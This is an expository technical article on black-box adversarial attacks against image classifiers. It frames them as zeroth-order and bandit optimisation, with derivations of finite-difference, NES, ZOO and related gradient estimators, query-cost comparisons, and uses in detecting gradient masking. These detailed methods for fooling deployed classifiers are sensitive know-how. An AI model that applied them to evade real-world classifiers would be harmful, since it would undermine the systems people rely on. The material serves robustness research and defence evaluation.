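# Black-box adversarial attacks as zeroth-order and bandit optimisation

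## Attacking a model that can only be queried

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and score each class on a fixed list. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) shows one of the original cases, in which the network AlexNet classified a picture of a dog as an ostrich after the attackers added a faint pattern to it.

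In the white-box setting, an attacker has the whole model, including its weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and each input submitted counts as one query. Since 2017, researchers have treated black-box attacks as optimisation without access to gradients. Since 2018, they have also treated them as bandit problems, in which a player learns only the result of the move just made. Both approaches imitate a white-box attack, so this section describes that attack first.

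### The attack as a maximisation

Treat the image as a vector x of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and let y be its correct class. A loss function L(x, y) turns the model's scores into a single number, low when the model favours the correct class and high when it does not. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, pose the attack as a constrained maximisation:

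maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The points that satisfy the constraint form an lp ball of radius ε around x, and p determines how the change is measured. The l2 ball uses ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or all of them slightly. In the l-infinity ball only the largest single change counts. With brightness running from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, every channel of every pixel may change by up to 8 at the same time. The same ε therefore allows a much larger total change in the l-infinity ball. For the classifier Inception v3, where d is 268,203, a corner of that ball lies about 518 times ε (the square root of d times ε) from x in l2 distance.

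This is the untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises L(x′, t) to make the model predict a particular class t. In either case, the attacker can stop as soon as the model returns a label the attacker wants, usually well before the loss is fully optimised.

Small lp changes are a narrow model of what real attackers do, and they exclude, for example, a conspicuous sticker on a road sign. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this but justify using the model by arguing that a classifier that fails against small lp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

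If the attacker can compute the gradient g, the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each coordinate of the image, the problem becomes a climb. A small step of size η in direction s raises the loss by roughly η⟨g, s⟩, where ⟨g, s⟩ is the inner product. Projected gradient ascent repeats three operations. (The literature calls it PGD, for projected gradient descent, since climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

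1. Compute g at the current point. The climb starts at x itself or at a random point in the ball.
2. Take a step of size η in the direction that has the largest inner product with g among all directions of length 1 in the chosen norm. For l2 that is the normalised gradient, g/‖g‖₂. For l-infinity it is sign(g): every coordinate moves by the full η, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
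3. If the new point lies outside the ball, replace it with the nearest point inside. For l2 this means shrinking the total change back to length ε. For l-infinity it means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value.

If the gradient is g = (3, −4), the l2 direction is (0.6, −0.8) and the loss rises at rate 5. The l-infinity direction is (1, −1), and the loss rises at rate 7. The sign step does not depend on the size of the gradient's entries, so an l-infinity attacker who has to estimate the gradient needs only their signs.

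The climb may not end at the highest point in the ball, because a network's loss has many local maxima. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The maxima lay far apart but had similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much better points than PGD. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), so the evidence is only suggestive for larger models.

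Attackers use white-box access in the first operation, to compute g by backpropagation. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network's layers and needs the weights and the intermediate values at each layer. An attacker who can only query the model over the internet has neither, and can at best learn the value of L at chosen points. Even this depends on what the model returns.

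### What the answers reveal

With score feedback, the model returns class scores, so the attacker can compute the loss of every image submitted. With label feedback, it returns only the predicted class. A small change to the image usually leaves that class the same, so the attacker can't tell whether the change helped. Attackers with only label feedback commonly start from an image that the model already misclassifies and reduce its distance to x while keeping the label wrong, as *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) formulates the problem.

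Many commercial services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and found only one designed for this case. When they adapted a strong score-based attack to use only the top class and its score, an existing label-only attack still did better at most query counts. The extra information should let an attack succeed with fewer queries, but published attacks evidently do not always exploit it.

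A transfer attack uses no feedback from the target. The attacker runs PGD, or a refinement of it, on a surrogate model they own, then submits the result to the target in the hope that both models err on the same image. How often this works depends on how similar the models are and on the attacker's goal. On ImageNet, *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reported that targeted examples transferred at best 0.2% of the time from a single surrogate and 3.4% from an ensemble, while gradient-based attacks almost always succeeded. Transfer methods have improved a good deal since then. The best pair of methods in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues reached 78.5%, though for untargeted attacks, which are easier. *RobustBlack* (2024) still describes query-based attacks as generally more successful. The two approaches also combine well, since the attacker can use the surrogate to choose promising queries.

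### Counting queries

Researchers judge a query-based attack by its success rate (the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example), the mean or median number of queries per image, and the query budget, which is the number of queries after which the attacker gives up on an image. The budget reflects real constraints, which Suya and colleagues list as rate limits, the price of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion. They note that an attacker who has an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware may face none of these. A success rate means little without the budget, because budgets differ widely between experiments. Ilyas and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image in their untargeted attacks, while Suya and colleagues allowed 100,000 in a targeted one.

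The mean query count can be misleading because researchers often calculate it over successful attacks alone, so an attack can lower its mean by failing on difficult images. Ilyas and colleagues compared two l-infinity attacks on Inception v3: NES, which estimates each gradient afresh from random directions, and a bandit attack that carries its estimate over from step to step. Counting successes only, NES needed 1,735 queries on average and the bandit attack 1,781. But NES failed on 22.2% of the images and the bandit attack on 11.6%, and on the images that NES solved, the bandit attack needed only 1,214 queries on average. Its overall mean was higher because it also solved harder images. If it solved everything that NES solved, those extra images took nearly 6,000 queries each on average.

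One remedy is to count every failure as using the full query budget. With the figures above, this gives about 3,570 queries for NES and 2,730 for the bandit attack, a clear difference in the other direction. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports its results both ways. However, counting failures this way makes the result depend on the budget. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, any attack that succeeds on fewer than half the images has a median of 10,000, however quick its successes were. The least misleading comparison uses only the images that both attacks solve and gives their success rates alongside.

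### Zeroth-order optimisation and the bandit game

Zeroth-order optimisation uses function values but no gradients, which are first-order information. Suppose the loss at the current image is 1.20. The attacker adds a small pattern v, queries the model again and gets 1.23, then tries another pattern w of the same size instead and gets 1.19. The attacker now has reason to move along v and away from w, without having seen the model's weights. By repeating such comparisons (finite differences) over enough patterns, the attacker can estimate the gradient and use the estimate in PGD in place of the true gradient.

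In the bandit game, a player chooses an action in each round and then learns the loss of that action only. The losses may change from one round to the next. For example, a commuter who picks one of three roads every morning learns how long that road took that day, but not how long the other two would have taken. Theorists measure the player's performance by regret, which is the player's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action in hindsight. If the commuter drove for 3,200 minutes over a season, but would have driven for 3,000 by always taking the best single road, the regret is 200 minutes.

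Ilyas and colleagues turn an attack into such a game by letting the action be a guess at the direction of the gradient. The loss is the negative of the inner product between the guess and the true gradient. The attacker can approximate this loss with queries, without knowing the gradient. This formulation is useful because the gradient usually changes little as the image changes, so the attacker can update the previous guess at each step instead of starting again.

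### Why defenders run these attacks

A defence can stop PGD without removing any adversarial examples by putting an operation that blocks gradients, such as rounding, in front of the classifier. Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. An attack that works from loss values does not need the gradient, so evaluators can use it to test whether a defence has made the classifier more robust or only harder to differentiate.

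*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested defences with SPSA, a gradient-free method that compares the loss at two opposite points along a random direction. A defence that compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet against examples transferred from the undefended model, but 0% against SPSA. SPSA also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which first cleans each image with a generative model, from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

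Some defences failed for reasons other than masked gradients. Uesato and colleagues broke two others, a learned denoiser and random resizing and padding, with ordinary gradient attacks on the full defended system. The original tests had attacked surrogates instead. On a network trained against adversarial examples, SPSA was weaker than PGD, as expected when gradients are informative. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. A white-box attacker can always run a black-box attack as well, so if the black-box attack finds more adversarial examples than PGD, something is wrong with the gradients or with how the evaluator used them.

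Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass the usual five checks for gradient masking and still appear robust because its gradients are masked. Evaluators nonetheless use gradient-free attacks. The test suite AutoAttack includes one, Square, alongside several gradient-based attacks, and *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used Square as one of several checks for masking.

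### Three meanings of "optimal"

Attackers and evaluators both want to know how good a query-based attack can get. Papers in this field prove that certain methods are "optimal", but the word can refer to at least three separate questions.

One problem is estimating a single gradient. Given a fixed image and k queries, the goal is to find the procedure that returns the unit vector with the largest expected inner product with the true gradient. Ilyas and colleagues define this problem and prove their optimality theorems for it. Their experiments show that an optimal estimator in this sense need not give the most query-efficient attack. After arguing that the leading method of the time was optimal as an estimator, they built attacks that needed two to four times fewer queries by using information about the gradient that the theorems assume the attacker lacks.

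Optimisation theorists usually measure a method's speed by how many function values it needs, in the worst case over a class such as all smooth convex functions, to come within a given distance of the optimum. This number depends only partly on the quality of each gradient estimate. Many rough estimates, each followed by a small step, may need fewer function values in total than a few precise ones. But a network's loss may lie outside the class, and an attacker who needs only a changed label can stop before the optimum.

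Someone responsible for a deployed model would rather know the fewest queries with which any attacker could succeed, including attackers who never estimate a gradient and those who have a good surrogate model. If an adversarial example transfers from the surrogate, one query is enough to confirm it, regardless of how well gradient estimation works. A lower bound on the number of queries must therefore specify what attackers know beforehand, what the model's answers reveal, and which models the bound covers.

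## Estimating a gradient from loss values

Let f(x) be the loss of an image x, with the correct class held fixed. An attacker with score feedback can compute f at any image with one query, but PGD needs the gradient g. Attackers usually estimate g from directional derivatives. The directional derivative along v is the rate at which the loss changes as the image moves along v, and it equals the inner product ⟨g, v⟩. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still lists gradient estimation as one of two common approaches to score-based attacks, alongside random search.

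### Finite differences

Let v have length 1, and move the image a distance h along it. The forward difference is

(f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h

This is the average slope of the loss between x and x + hv, whereas the attacker wants the slope at x itself. To bound the gap, suppose that f is M-smooth: between any two images, the gradient changes by at most M times the distance between them. At distance t from x, the slope along v then differs from its starting value by at most Mt. The average of Mt for t between 0 and h is Mh/2, so

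|(f(x + hv) − f(x)) / h − ⟨g, v⟩| ≤ Mh/2

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves the same bound. If the loss rises from 1.20 to 1.23 over a distance of 0.1, the forward difference is 0.3. With M = 2, the true derivative lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

The two-sided difference uses a point on each side of x:

(f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h

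In the two-sided difference, the second-order term of the loss is the same at both points, so it cancels in the subtraction. The remaining error is at most Th²/6, where T bounds the third derivative along v. Halving h therefore halves the forward bound but quarters the two-sided one. If f is only M-smooth, the two methods have the same worst-case bound. Along m directions, two-sided differences need 2m queries, while forward differences need m + 1 because they all share the value f(x).

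Many networks are not M-smooth for any M because they use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. These units put kinks in the loss, where the gradient jumps. The bounds are guaranteed only between kinks, so for such networks they are a rough guide.

### How noise changes the best step

Going by the bounds alone, h should be as small as possible. But the values of f carry errors too, because computers have limited precision, services round their scores, and some defences add noise deliberately. Suppose each answer has an independent error with standard deviation s. The difference of two answers has an error of √2·s, and dividing by h magnifies it. The total error is then about

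Mh/2 + √2·s/h

As h grows, the bias grows and the noise term shrinks. Minimising their sum over h gives the best step, h = √(2√2·s/M), or about 1.7·√(s/M). At this step the two terms are equal and add up to about 1.7·√(sM), so quadrupling the noise doubles both the best step and the error. With M = 1, the best step is about 0.0017 for noise of one millionth and 0.017 for noise of one ten-thousandth. For the two-sided difference, where the bias is Th²/6, the same calculation gives a best step that grows with the cube root of s.

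An attacker knows neither M nor s. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues accordingly treat h as a parameter to tune by trial.

### One coordinate at a time

The most direct way to estimate g is to use each coordinate of the image in turn as the direction v. Each difference gives one entry of the gradient. A full forward estimate needs d + 1 queries, which is 268,204 for Inception v3, and a two-sided one needs 536,406. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, say that one evaluation of this network takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds, the two-sided estimate takes about three hours. For a commercial service, the obstacle is the price of queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, mention an image classifier from the company Clarifai that cost at least $2.40 per thousand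 queries after the first 2,500. At that price, one forward estimate costs about $640, and PGD needs a new estimate at every step.

Chen and colleagues designed ZOO to update the image without estimating the full gradient. It follows a white-box attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner rather than PGD, minimising the squared l2 distance to the original image plus a constant times a loss. The loss compares the logarithms of the class scores because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class, leaving the other raw scores close to zero.

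In each iteration ZOO picks 128 coordinates, measures a two-sided difference with h = 0.0001 along each (256 queries), and updates all 128 together. It sets the size of each update with Adam, an optimiser that scales every coordinate's step by running averages of its past gradients. One more query, at x itself, would also give the second derivative in each coordinate and allow a Newton step, but Adam was faster.

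For large images, ZOO also reduces the number of variables it searches over from 268,203 to 3,072. It searches for a pattern of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours and enlarges it by interpolation before adding it to the image. On 150 ImageNet images, the untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time with a limit of 1,500 iterations per image, which allows 192,000 coordinate derivatives, or 384,000 queries. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack succeeded on every image, with about a third of the distortion.

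For some images, the small pattern has too few adjustable values for the attack to succeed. Chen and colleagues took a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed and tried to make the network label it a grand piano. They started with the 32 × 32 pattern, enlarged it twice during the attack, and from then on sampled more coordinates in regions where the pattern had already changed a lot. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without the gradual enlargement, it failed within its 20,000 iterations.

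Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for ways to make the number of queries independent of d. One way is to divide the coordinates into random groups, shift each group together, and use the measured slope for all its members. With groups of 100, a two-sided estimate for Inception v3 takes about 5,400 queries instead of 536,406, but it assigns the same slope to coordinates whose true derivatives may differ in sign. The other way is to measure slopes only along the principal components of the image data, the directions in which images vary most. This works to the extent that the gradient lies along those directions.

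### Random directions

An attacker can also change every coordinate at once, at random. Let u be a vector whose d entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Measure the directional derivative ⟨g, u⟩ and multiply u by it. The average of this product over all u is g, because the entries of u have variance 1 and are uncorrelated:

E[⟨g, u⟩u] = E[uuᵀ]g = g

Vectors with entries of +1 or −1 chosen by coin flips have the same property. For the gradient (3, −4), the direction (1, −1) has derivative 7 and contributes (7, −7), and the direction (1, 1) has derivative −1 and contributes (−1, −1). Neither contribution is close to the gradient, but their average is exactly (3, −4). Two perpendicular directions are enough in two dimensions, but a few dozen directions in 268,203 dimensions give only a very rough estimate.

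This argument assumes exact derivatives. Gaussian smoothing, which Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, made the basis of their optimisation methods, covers steps of any length. Replace the loss at x by its average over a cloud of random points around x:

f_h(x) = E[f(x + hu)]

Write z = x + hu, so that the average becomes an integral of f(z) times the normal density of z, centred at x with standard deviation h. Now x appears only in the density. Differentiating the density with respect to x multiplies it by (z − x)/h², which equals u/h. Hence

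∇f_h(x) = (1/h)·E[f(x + hu)u]

Nothing in this calculation required a derivative of f, so the smoothed loss has a gradient even where the original has a kink. Since u averages to zero, subtracting f(x) inside the expectation changes nothing. And since u and −u are equally likely, a two-sided version is just as valid:

∇f_h(x) = E[((f(x + hu) − f(x)) / h)u] = E[((f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)) / 2h)u]

Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo set out all three forms, which have the same average but very different variances. With a loss of 1.20 and h = 0.001, the form that uses a single loss value multiplies every direction by about 1,200, even if the loss doesn't rise along it. If the directional derivative is 1, the factor is 1,201, and the attacker has to average over an enormous number of draws to detect the extra 1, whereas taking the difference between two loss values cancels the 1,200.

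The estimate is biased towards ∇f_h(x), the average gradient over the cloud, whose points lie about h√d from x. For an M-smooth loss, this smoothed gradient differs from g by at most Mh√d. With h = 0.001 on Inception v3, the cloud has a radius of about 0.52, although each coordinate moves by about 0.001. ZOO, by comparison, moves a single coordinate by 0.0001. The longer distance produces a larger change in the loss, which is easier to distinguish from noise.

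### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues reached the same estimator from a different starting point. Natural evolution strategies, or NES, is a family of methods that optimise a probability distribution over points instead of a single point. Let π(z|x) be the density of a search distribution centred at x. The method climbs the expected loss under π, whose gradient is

∇ₓE[f(z)] = ∫ f(z)∇ₓπ(z|x) dz = E[f(z)∇ₓ log π(z|x)]

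The second equality follows from multiplying and dividing by π, since ∇π/π = ∇ log π. Statisticians call ∇ log π the score function, which is unrelated to class scores. Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning rely on the same identity. If π is normal with standard deviation h, then log π is −‖z − x‖²/2h² plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/h² = u/h. This gives the smoothing formula again, (1/h)·E[f(x + hu)u].

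The attack draws its samples in mirrored pairs, using −u wherever it uses u, in order to reduce the scatter. With m pairs the estimate is

ĝ = (1/2mh)·Σ (f(x + hu_i) − f(x − hu_i))u_i

This is the average of m two-sided smoothing terms. The two derivations give the same vector for the same random draws, not just the same expectation. "Natural" refers to a correction for the geometry of the search distribution. When h is fixed, the correction changes the estimate's length but not its direction, so it has no effect on a sign step.

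To attack Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues took PGD sign steps with this estimate, adding momentum. They set h to 0.001 and the l-infinity limit to 0.05. On 1,000 ImageNet images with random target classes, the attack succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries. The whole attack thus typically cost less than a twentieth of one coordinate-wise gradient. They used 50 samples per estimate, which their text counts as 25 pairs, so the median corresponds to about 230 steps. (Their pseudocode would make it 50 pairs and half as many steps.)

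The NES paper describes its method as two to three orders of magnitude more query-efficient than ZOO and similar attacks, but acknowledges that it has no direct comparison, since ZOO minimises l2 distance and runs for a fixed number of iterations. A gap of that size is plausible, but the NES and ZOO papers alone aren't enough to establish how much of it comes from the gradient estimate.

### Six attacks in one scheme

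All of these attacks build an estimate of the form Σ w_i·u_i, where the weight w_i is a measured slope along the direction u_i, and then pass it to an optimiser. Three other attacks from the same period also use this form. Uesato and colleagues' SPSA attack uses directions with entries of +1 or −1. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, replaced ZO's coordinates with random directions of length 1 and multiplied the result by an adjustable factor b. In 2019, Sijia Liu and colleagues introduced ZO-signSGD, which keeps only the signs of a random-direction estimate. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, later tested ZO-signSGD against NES.

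| Attack | Directions | Weights | Update rule | Dimension reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | single coordinates, 128 per iteration | two-sided differences | Adam or Newton step on those coordinates | enlarges a small pattern |
| Bhagoji and colleagues | groups of coordinates, or principal components | two-sided differences | one sign step, or PGD | through the choice of directions |
| NES | normal vectors in mirrored pairs | two-sided differences | PGD sign step with momentum | none |
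| SPSA | vectors of +1 and −1 | two-sided differences | Adam, then projection into the ball | none |
| AutoZOOM | random unit vectors | forward differences times b | Adam | enlarges a small pattern, by interpolation or with a trained decoder |
| ZO-signSGD | random unit vectors | forward differences | sign step | none |

The comparison of ZOO and AutoZOOM is the most informative, because Tu and colleagues ran both in the same reduced space with the same loss and optimiser. In targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, ZOO succeeded on 76% and needed an average of 2.23 million queries to reach its first success. AutoZOOM, with the same interpolation, succeeded on all 50 and needed an average of 14,229. Replacing the interpolation with a trained autoencoder, whose decoder turns a short code into a full-sized pattern, lowered AutoZOOM's average only to 13,525. Without any reduction in dimension,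 AutoZOOM could not succeed within 200,000 queries, so reducing the dimension mattered far more than how it was done.

A random direction gives the attacker no more information about the gradient than a random coordinate does, although Tu and colleagues credit their gradient estimator for the improvement over ZOO. Cheng and colleagues show that an estimate from m random perpendicular directions has an expected alignment of m/d with the true gradient. A random choice of m coordinates does equally well because it captures, on average, m/d of the gradient's squared length.

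The attacks differ in how far they move per query. ZOO uses 256 queries to change 128 of the 3,072 numbers, while AutoZOOM changes all 3,072 after two queries, though in a much less reliable direction. If both take Adam steps of the same size, a rough calculation suggests that AutoZOOM makes about √3,072, or 55, times more progress per query. That would account for much of the 156-fold gap. AutoZOOM is faster, but it has roughly three times the distortion at the first success.

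Settings affect the results of even nearly identical attacks. NES and ZO-signSGD both take sign steps along sums of random directions. Wang ran both on 1,000 ImageNet images with the parameters their inventors suggest, an l-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Against Inception v3, NES failed on 13.2% of images and averaged 1,763 queries, while ZO-signSGD failed on 10.6% and averaged 927. In *Prior Convictions*, NES had a failure rate nine percentage points higher than in Wang's test, against the same network and with the same budget. A difference of a few percentage points between two such attacks is therefore weak evidence about their estimators.

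### Why a rough estimate can be enough

Measured by mean squared error, these estimates are very poor. Tu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of their estimate and choose b to minimise that bound. When m is much smaller than d, the best b is about m, and the bound is about 4‖g‖² even if the finite differences are exact. Guessing zero for every entry gives an error of only ‖g‖². Calculating the error of the estimate directly, instead of bounding it, gives about (1 − m/d)‖g‖², which is hardly better than guessing zero.

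But squared error penalises an estimate for having the wrong length, even though the optimiser resets the length. The loss increases with the inner product of the step and g. Chen and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that accurate gradients are usually unnecessary, citing the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that takes a single PGD step using only the signs of the gradient.

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas and colleagues) measured how many of the gradient's signs an attacker needs. The researchers computed the true gradient for each of 1,000 random ImageNet images, set a chosen share of the signs correctly and the rest at random, and took one step of 0.05 in every coordinate. With a random 20% of the signs set correctly, the model misclassified more than 60% of the images. This figure includes any images that random noise of the same size would have caused the model to misclassify.

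Setting 20% of the signs correctly and the rest at random makes about 60% of them correct, because half of the random ones are right by chance. If the loss is roughly linear over the step, changing every coordinate by 0.05 in the correct direction raises the loss by about 0.05 times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The 20% set correctly contribute a fifth of that on average, and the contributions of the other 80% nearly cancel. An attacker who knows a fifth of the signs therefore does about as well as one who knows them all but can change each coordinate by only 0.01. The attack's success on most images is thus stronger evidence that the classifier is fragile than that the gradient estimate is good.

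The team also tried correctly setting the signs of the gradient entries largest in magnitude, rather than those of randomly chosen entries. Getting these signs right raises the loss more. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the largest fifth account for about 44% of the possible rise.

An estimate from a few dozen random directions is much worse than the one in the single-step experiment. With 25 directions on Inception v3, the expected alignment is 25/268,203, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.01. If the gradient's entries are roughly normal, a sign step gains a share of the possible rise equal to the cosine, so each NES step gains about 1%, compared with 20% in the experiment. A 20% gain in one step would take an alignment of 0.04, or about 10,700 directions. The experiment shows that attackers don't need most of the gradient, but it doesn't explain why NES works with so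 little of it.

NES works because its errors are random and largely cancel over many steps. Suppose the loss is exactly linear, so that the gradient is the same everywhere, and the attacker moves along each estimate without rounding it to signs. Then 430 steps with 25 directions each lead to the same place as one step with 10,750 directions, so the attacker loses nothing by moving early. On a real, curved loss, moving early also lets the attacker measure the slope at the new point and stop as soon as the label changes. AutoZOOM uses the minimum of one direction per step until the first success, then averages several to reduce the distortion. Tu and colleagues found little benefit in using more than four.

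Cheng and colleagues prove a version of this for smooth convex functions. After T steps with m directions each, their bound on the gap between the function's value and its minimum is proportional to d/m and falls as 1/T, so for long runs only the product mT matters. Similarly, Nesterov and Spokoiny conclude that random-direction methods usually need at most d times as many iterations as ordinary gradient methods. A coordinate-wise gradient takes d + 1 queries and a random-direction step only two, so by these bounds random directions spread the queries over many small steps but leave the worst-case total about the same. However, the bounds cover only convex functions, and a network's loss is not convex.

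Averaging over steps doesn't remove errors that point the same way every time. If h is so large that the smoothed loss has a different gradient from the real one, every estimate has the same bias, and using more queries makes their average converge to the wrong direction.

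## When least squares is the best gradient estimate

NES succeeds with estimates that barely correlate with the true gradient, so a more accurate estimator that used the same number of queries would be valuable. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues argued that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares and that least squares is optimal, so an attacker with no advance knowledge of the gradient can barely improve on NES. This conclusion is correct for the numbers of queries that attacks use, but the paper's three theorems do not prove it. A short geometric argument proves it and shows which assumptions the conclusion needs.

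### The gradient estimation problem

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current image. The gradient estimation problem is to find, from a limited number of loss values, a vector ĝ of length 1 that maximises

E[⟨ĝ, g⟩]

The attacker may choose each query based on earlier answers. The expectation is over the estimation procedure's random choices. The inner product measures how fast the loss rises along ĝ, and ĝ has length 1 so that a procedure can't score better just by returning a longer vector.

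A useful definition of "best" has to cover many possible gradients g, either by guaranteeing a result for every g or by averaging over a probability distribution of g. On a single image g is a fixed vector, so no procedure can beat one that ignores the queries and happens always to return g/‖g‖.

Suppose the loss is linear close to the image, so that a finite difference along a direction a_i gives exactly y_i = ⟨g, a_i⟩. (The letter y now stands for measurements, not for the correct class.) Write k such directions as the rows of a matrix A, with k rows and d columns. The measurements then form a system of linear equations:

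Ag = y

Count each measurement as one query, as Ilyas and colleagues do, ignoring the one extra query for the loss at the image itself. When k is less than d, infinitely many vectors solve the system, because adding anything perpendicular to all k directions leaves y unchanged. Minimum-norm least squares picks the shortest solution, while NES adds up the directions, each weighted by its measurement:

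ĝ_LS = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹y

ĝ_NES = Aᵀy

The NES formula leaves out a constant factor, which does not affect the direction. Otherwise, the two formulas differ only in (AAᵀ)⁻¹. The entries of AAᵀ are the inner products between the measured directions. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, AAᵀ is the identity matrix and the two estimates are the same. When the directions are not perpendicular, NES counts their overlap more than once.

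Take g = (3, 4, 0), with measurements along (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0). The measurements are 3 and 4.8. NES returns

3·(1, 0, 0) + 4.8·(0.8, 0.6, 0) = (6.84, 2.88, 0)

The cosine of the angle between this vector and g is 0.86. Both directions point mostly along the first coordinate, so NES exaggerates that coordinate. Least squares instead gives the directions weights of −2.33 and 6.67 and returns (3, 4, 0), which is exactly g.

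If the true gradient were (3, 4, 12), the measurements and both estimates would not change, but the cosine with the true gradient would fall to 0.38 for least squares and 0.33 for NES. In a real attack, nearly all of the gradient lies outside the measured directions, as the component of 12 does here, and the difference between the two methods is small compared with the effect of missing that part.

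### Comparing NES with least squares

Theorem 1 of *Prior Convictions* concerns directions whose entries are independent normal draws with variance 1/d, so that each direction has a length of about 1. For any p > 0, with probability at least 1 − p,

⟨ĝ_LS, g⟩ − ⟨ĝ_NES, g⟩ ≤ O(√((k/d)·log³(k/p)))·‖g‖²

The right-hand side of the bound tends to zero as d grows with k fixed, and Ilyas and colleagues take this as proof of equivalence. In Claim 1, they evaluate the bound for d = 300,000, roughly the size of an ImageNet picture, and get 5/4 of ‖g‖² for k = 100 and 1/2 of ‖g‖² for k = 10. They call the bound non-vacuous, and both figures remain in the version published at ICLR in 2019.

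These bounds are far larger than the quantities they compare. Each inner product averages only (k/d)‖g‖², which is 1/3,000 of ‖g‖² for k = 100 and 1/30,000 for k = 10. The least-squares inner product cannot exceed ‖g‖², and the NES one cannot be negative because it is a sum of squares, so the gap is at most ‖g‖² for any directions. A bound of 5/4 therefore adds nothing. The bound for k = 10 is tighter than ‖g‖², but it would almost certainly still hold if NES returned a vector of zeros.

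Part of the slack comes from one step in the proof, which bounds a sum of k squared measurements by d times the largest of them instead of k times. Correcting it multiplies the bound by k/d. Going by the figures in Claim 1, the gap is then at most 5/4 of a typical inner product for k = 100, and half of one for k = 10. The corrected bound does prove that the two methods converge as d grows with k fixed, but for k = 100 at ImageNet size it remains too loose to be useful. (The figures in Claim 1 also look too low. With natural logarithms, which the proof uses, the full formula gives at least 2.5 for k = 100.)

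A second problem is that the theorem compares inner products without fixing the lengths of the estimates. Doubling the NES estimate doubles its inner product with g but does not change its direction. The better comparison is alignment, the squared cosine between estimate and gradient. It can be calculated directly for both methods, though *Prior Convictions* does not include the calculation.

Substituting y = Ag into the least-squares formula gives the estimate Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Ag, which is the projection of g onto the span of the measured directions. The alignment is the share of g's squared length that lies in this span, which averages k/d when the span is a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space.

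For NES, scale the directions so that their entries have variance 1, and let g have length 1. The inner product of the estimate with g is the sum of k squared measurements, each averaging 1, so it averages k. The squared length of the estimate is the sum of y_i·y_j·⟨a_i, a_j⟩ over all pairs of directions. The k terms in which i equals j average d + 2 each, and the k(k − 1) others average 1 each, which makes k(d + k + 1) in total. Dividing the square of the average inner product by the average squared length gives

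k² / (k(d + k + 1)) = k/(d + k + 1)

This is a ratio of averages rather than the average of the ratio, but the two are close in high dimensions. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) derive a formula for unit-length random directions from any distribution. When all directions are equally likely, it gives almost the same result, k/(d + k − 1).

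| Measurements k, as a share of d | Alignment of least squares | Alignment of NES |
|---|---|---|
| 50 out of 268,203 | 0.000186 | 0.000186 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

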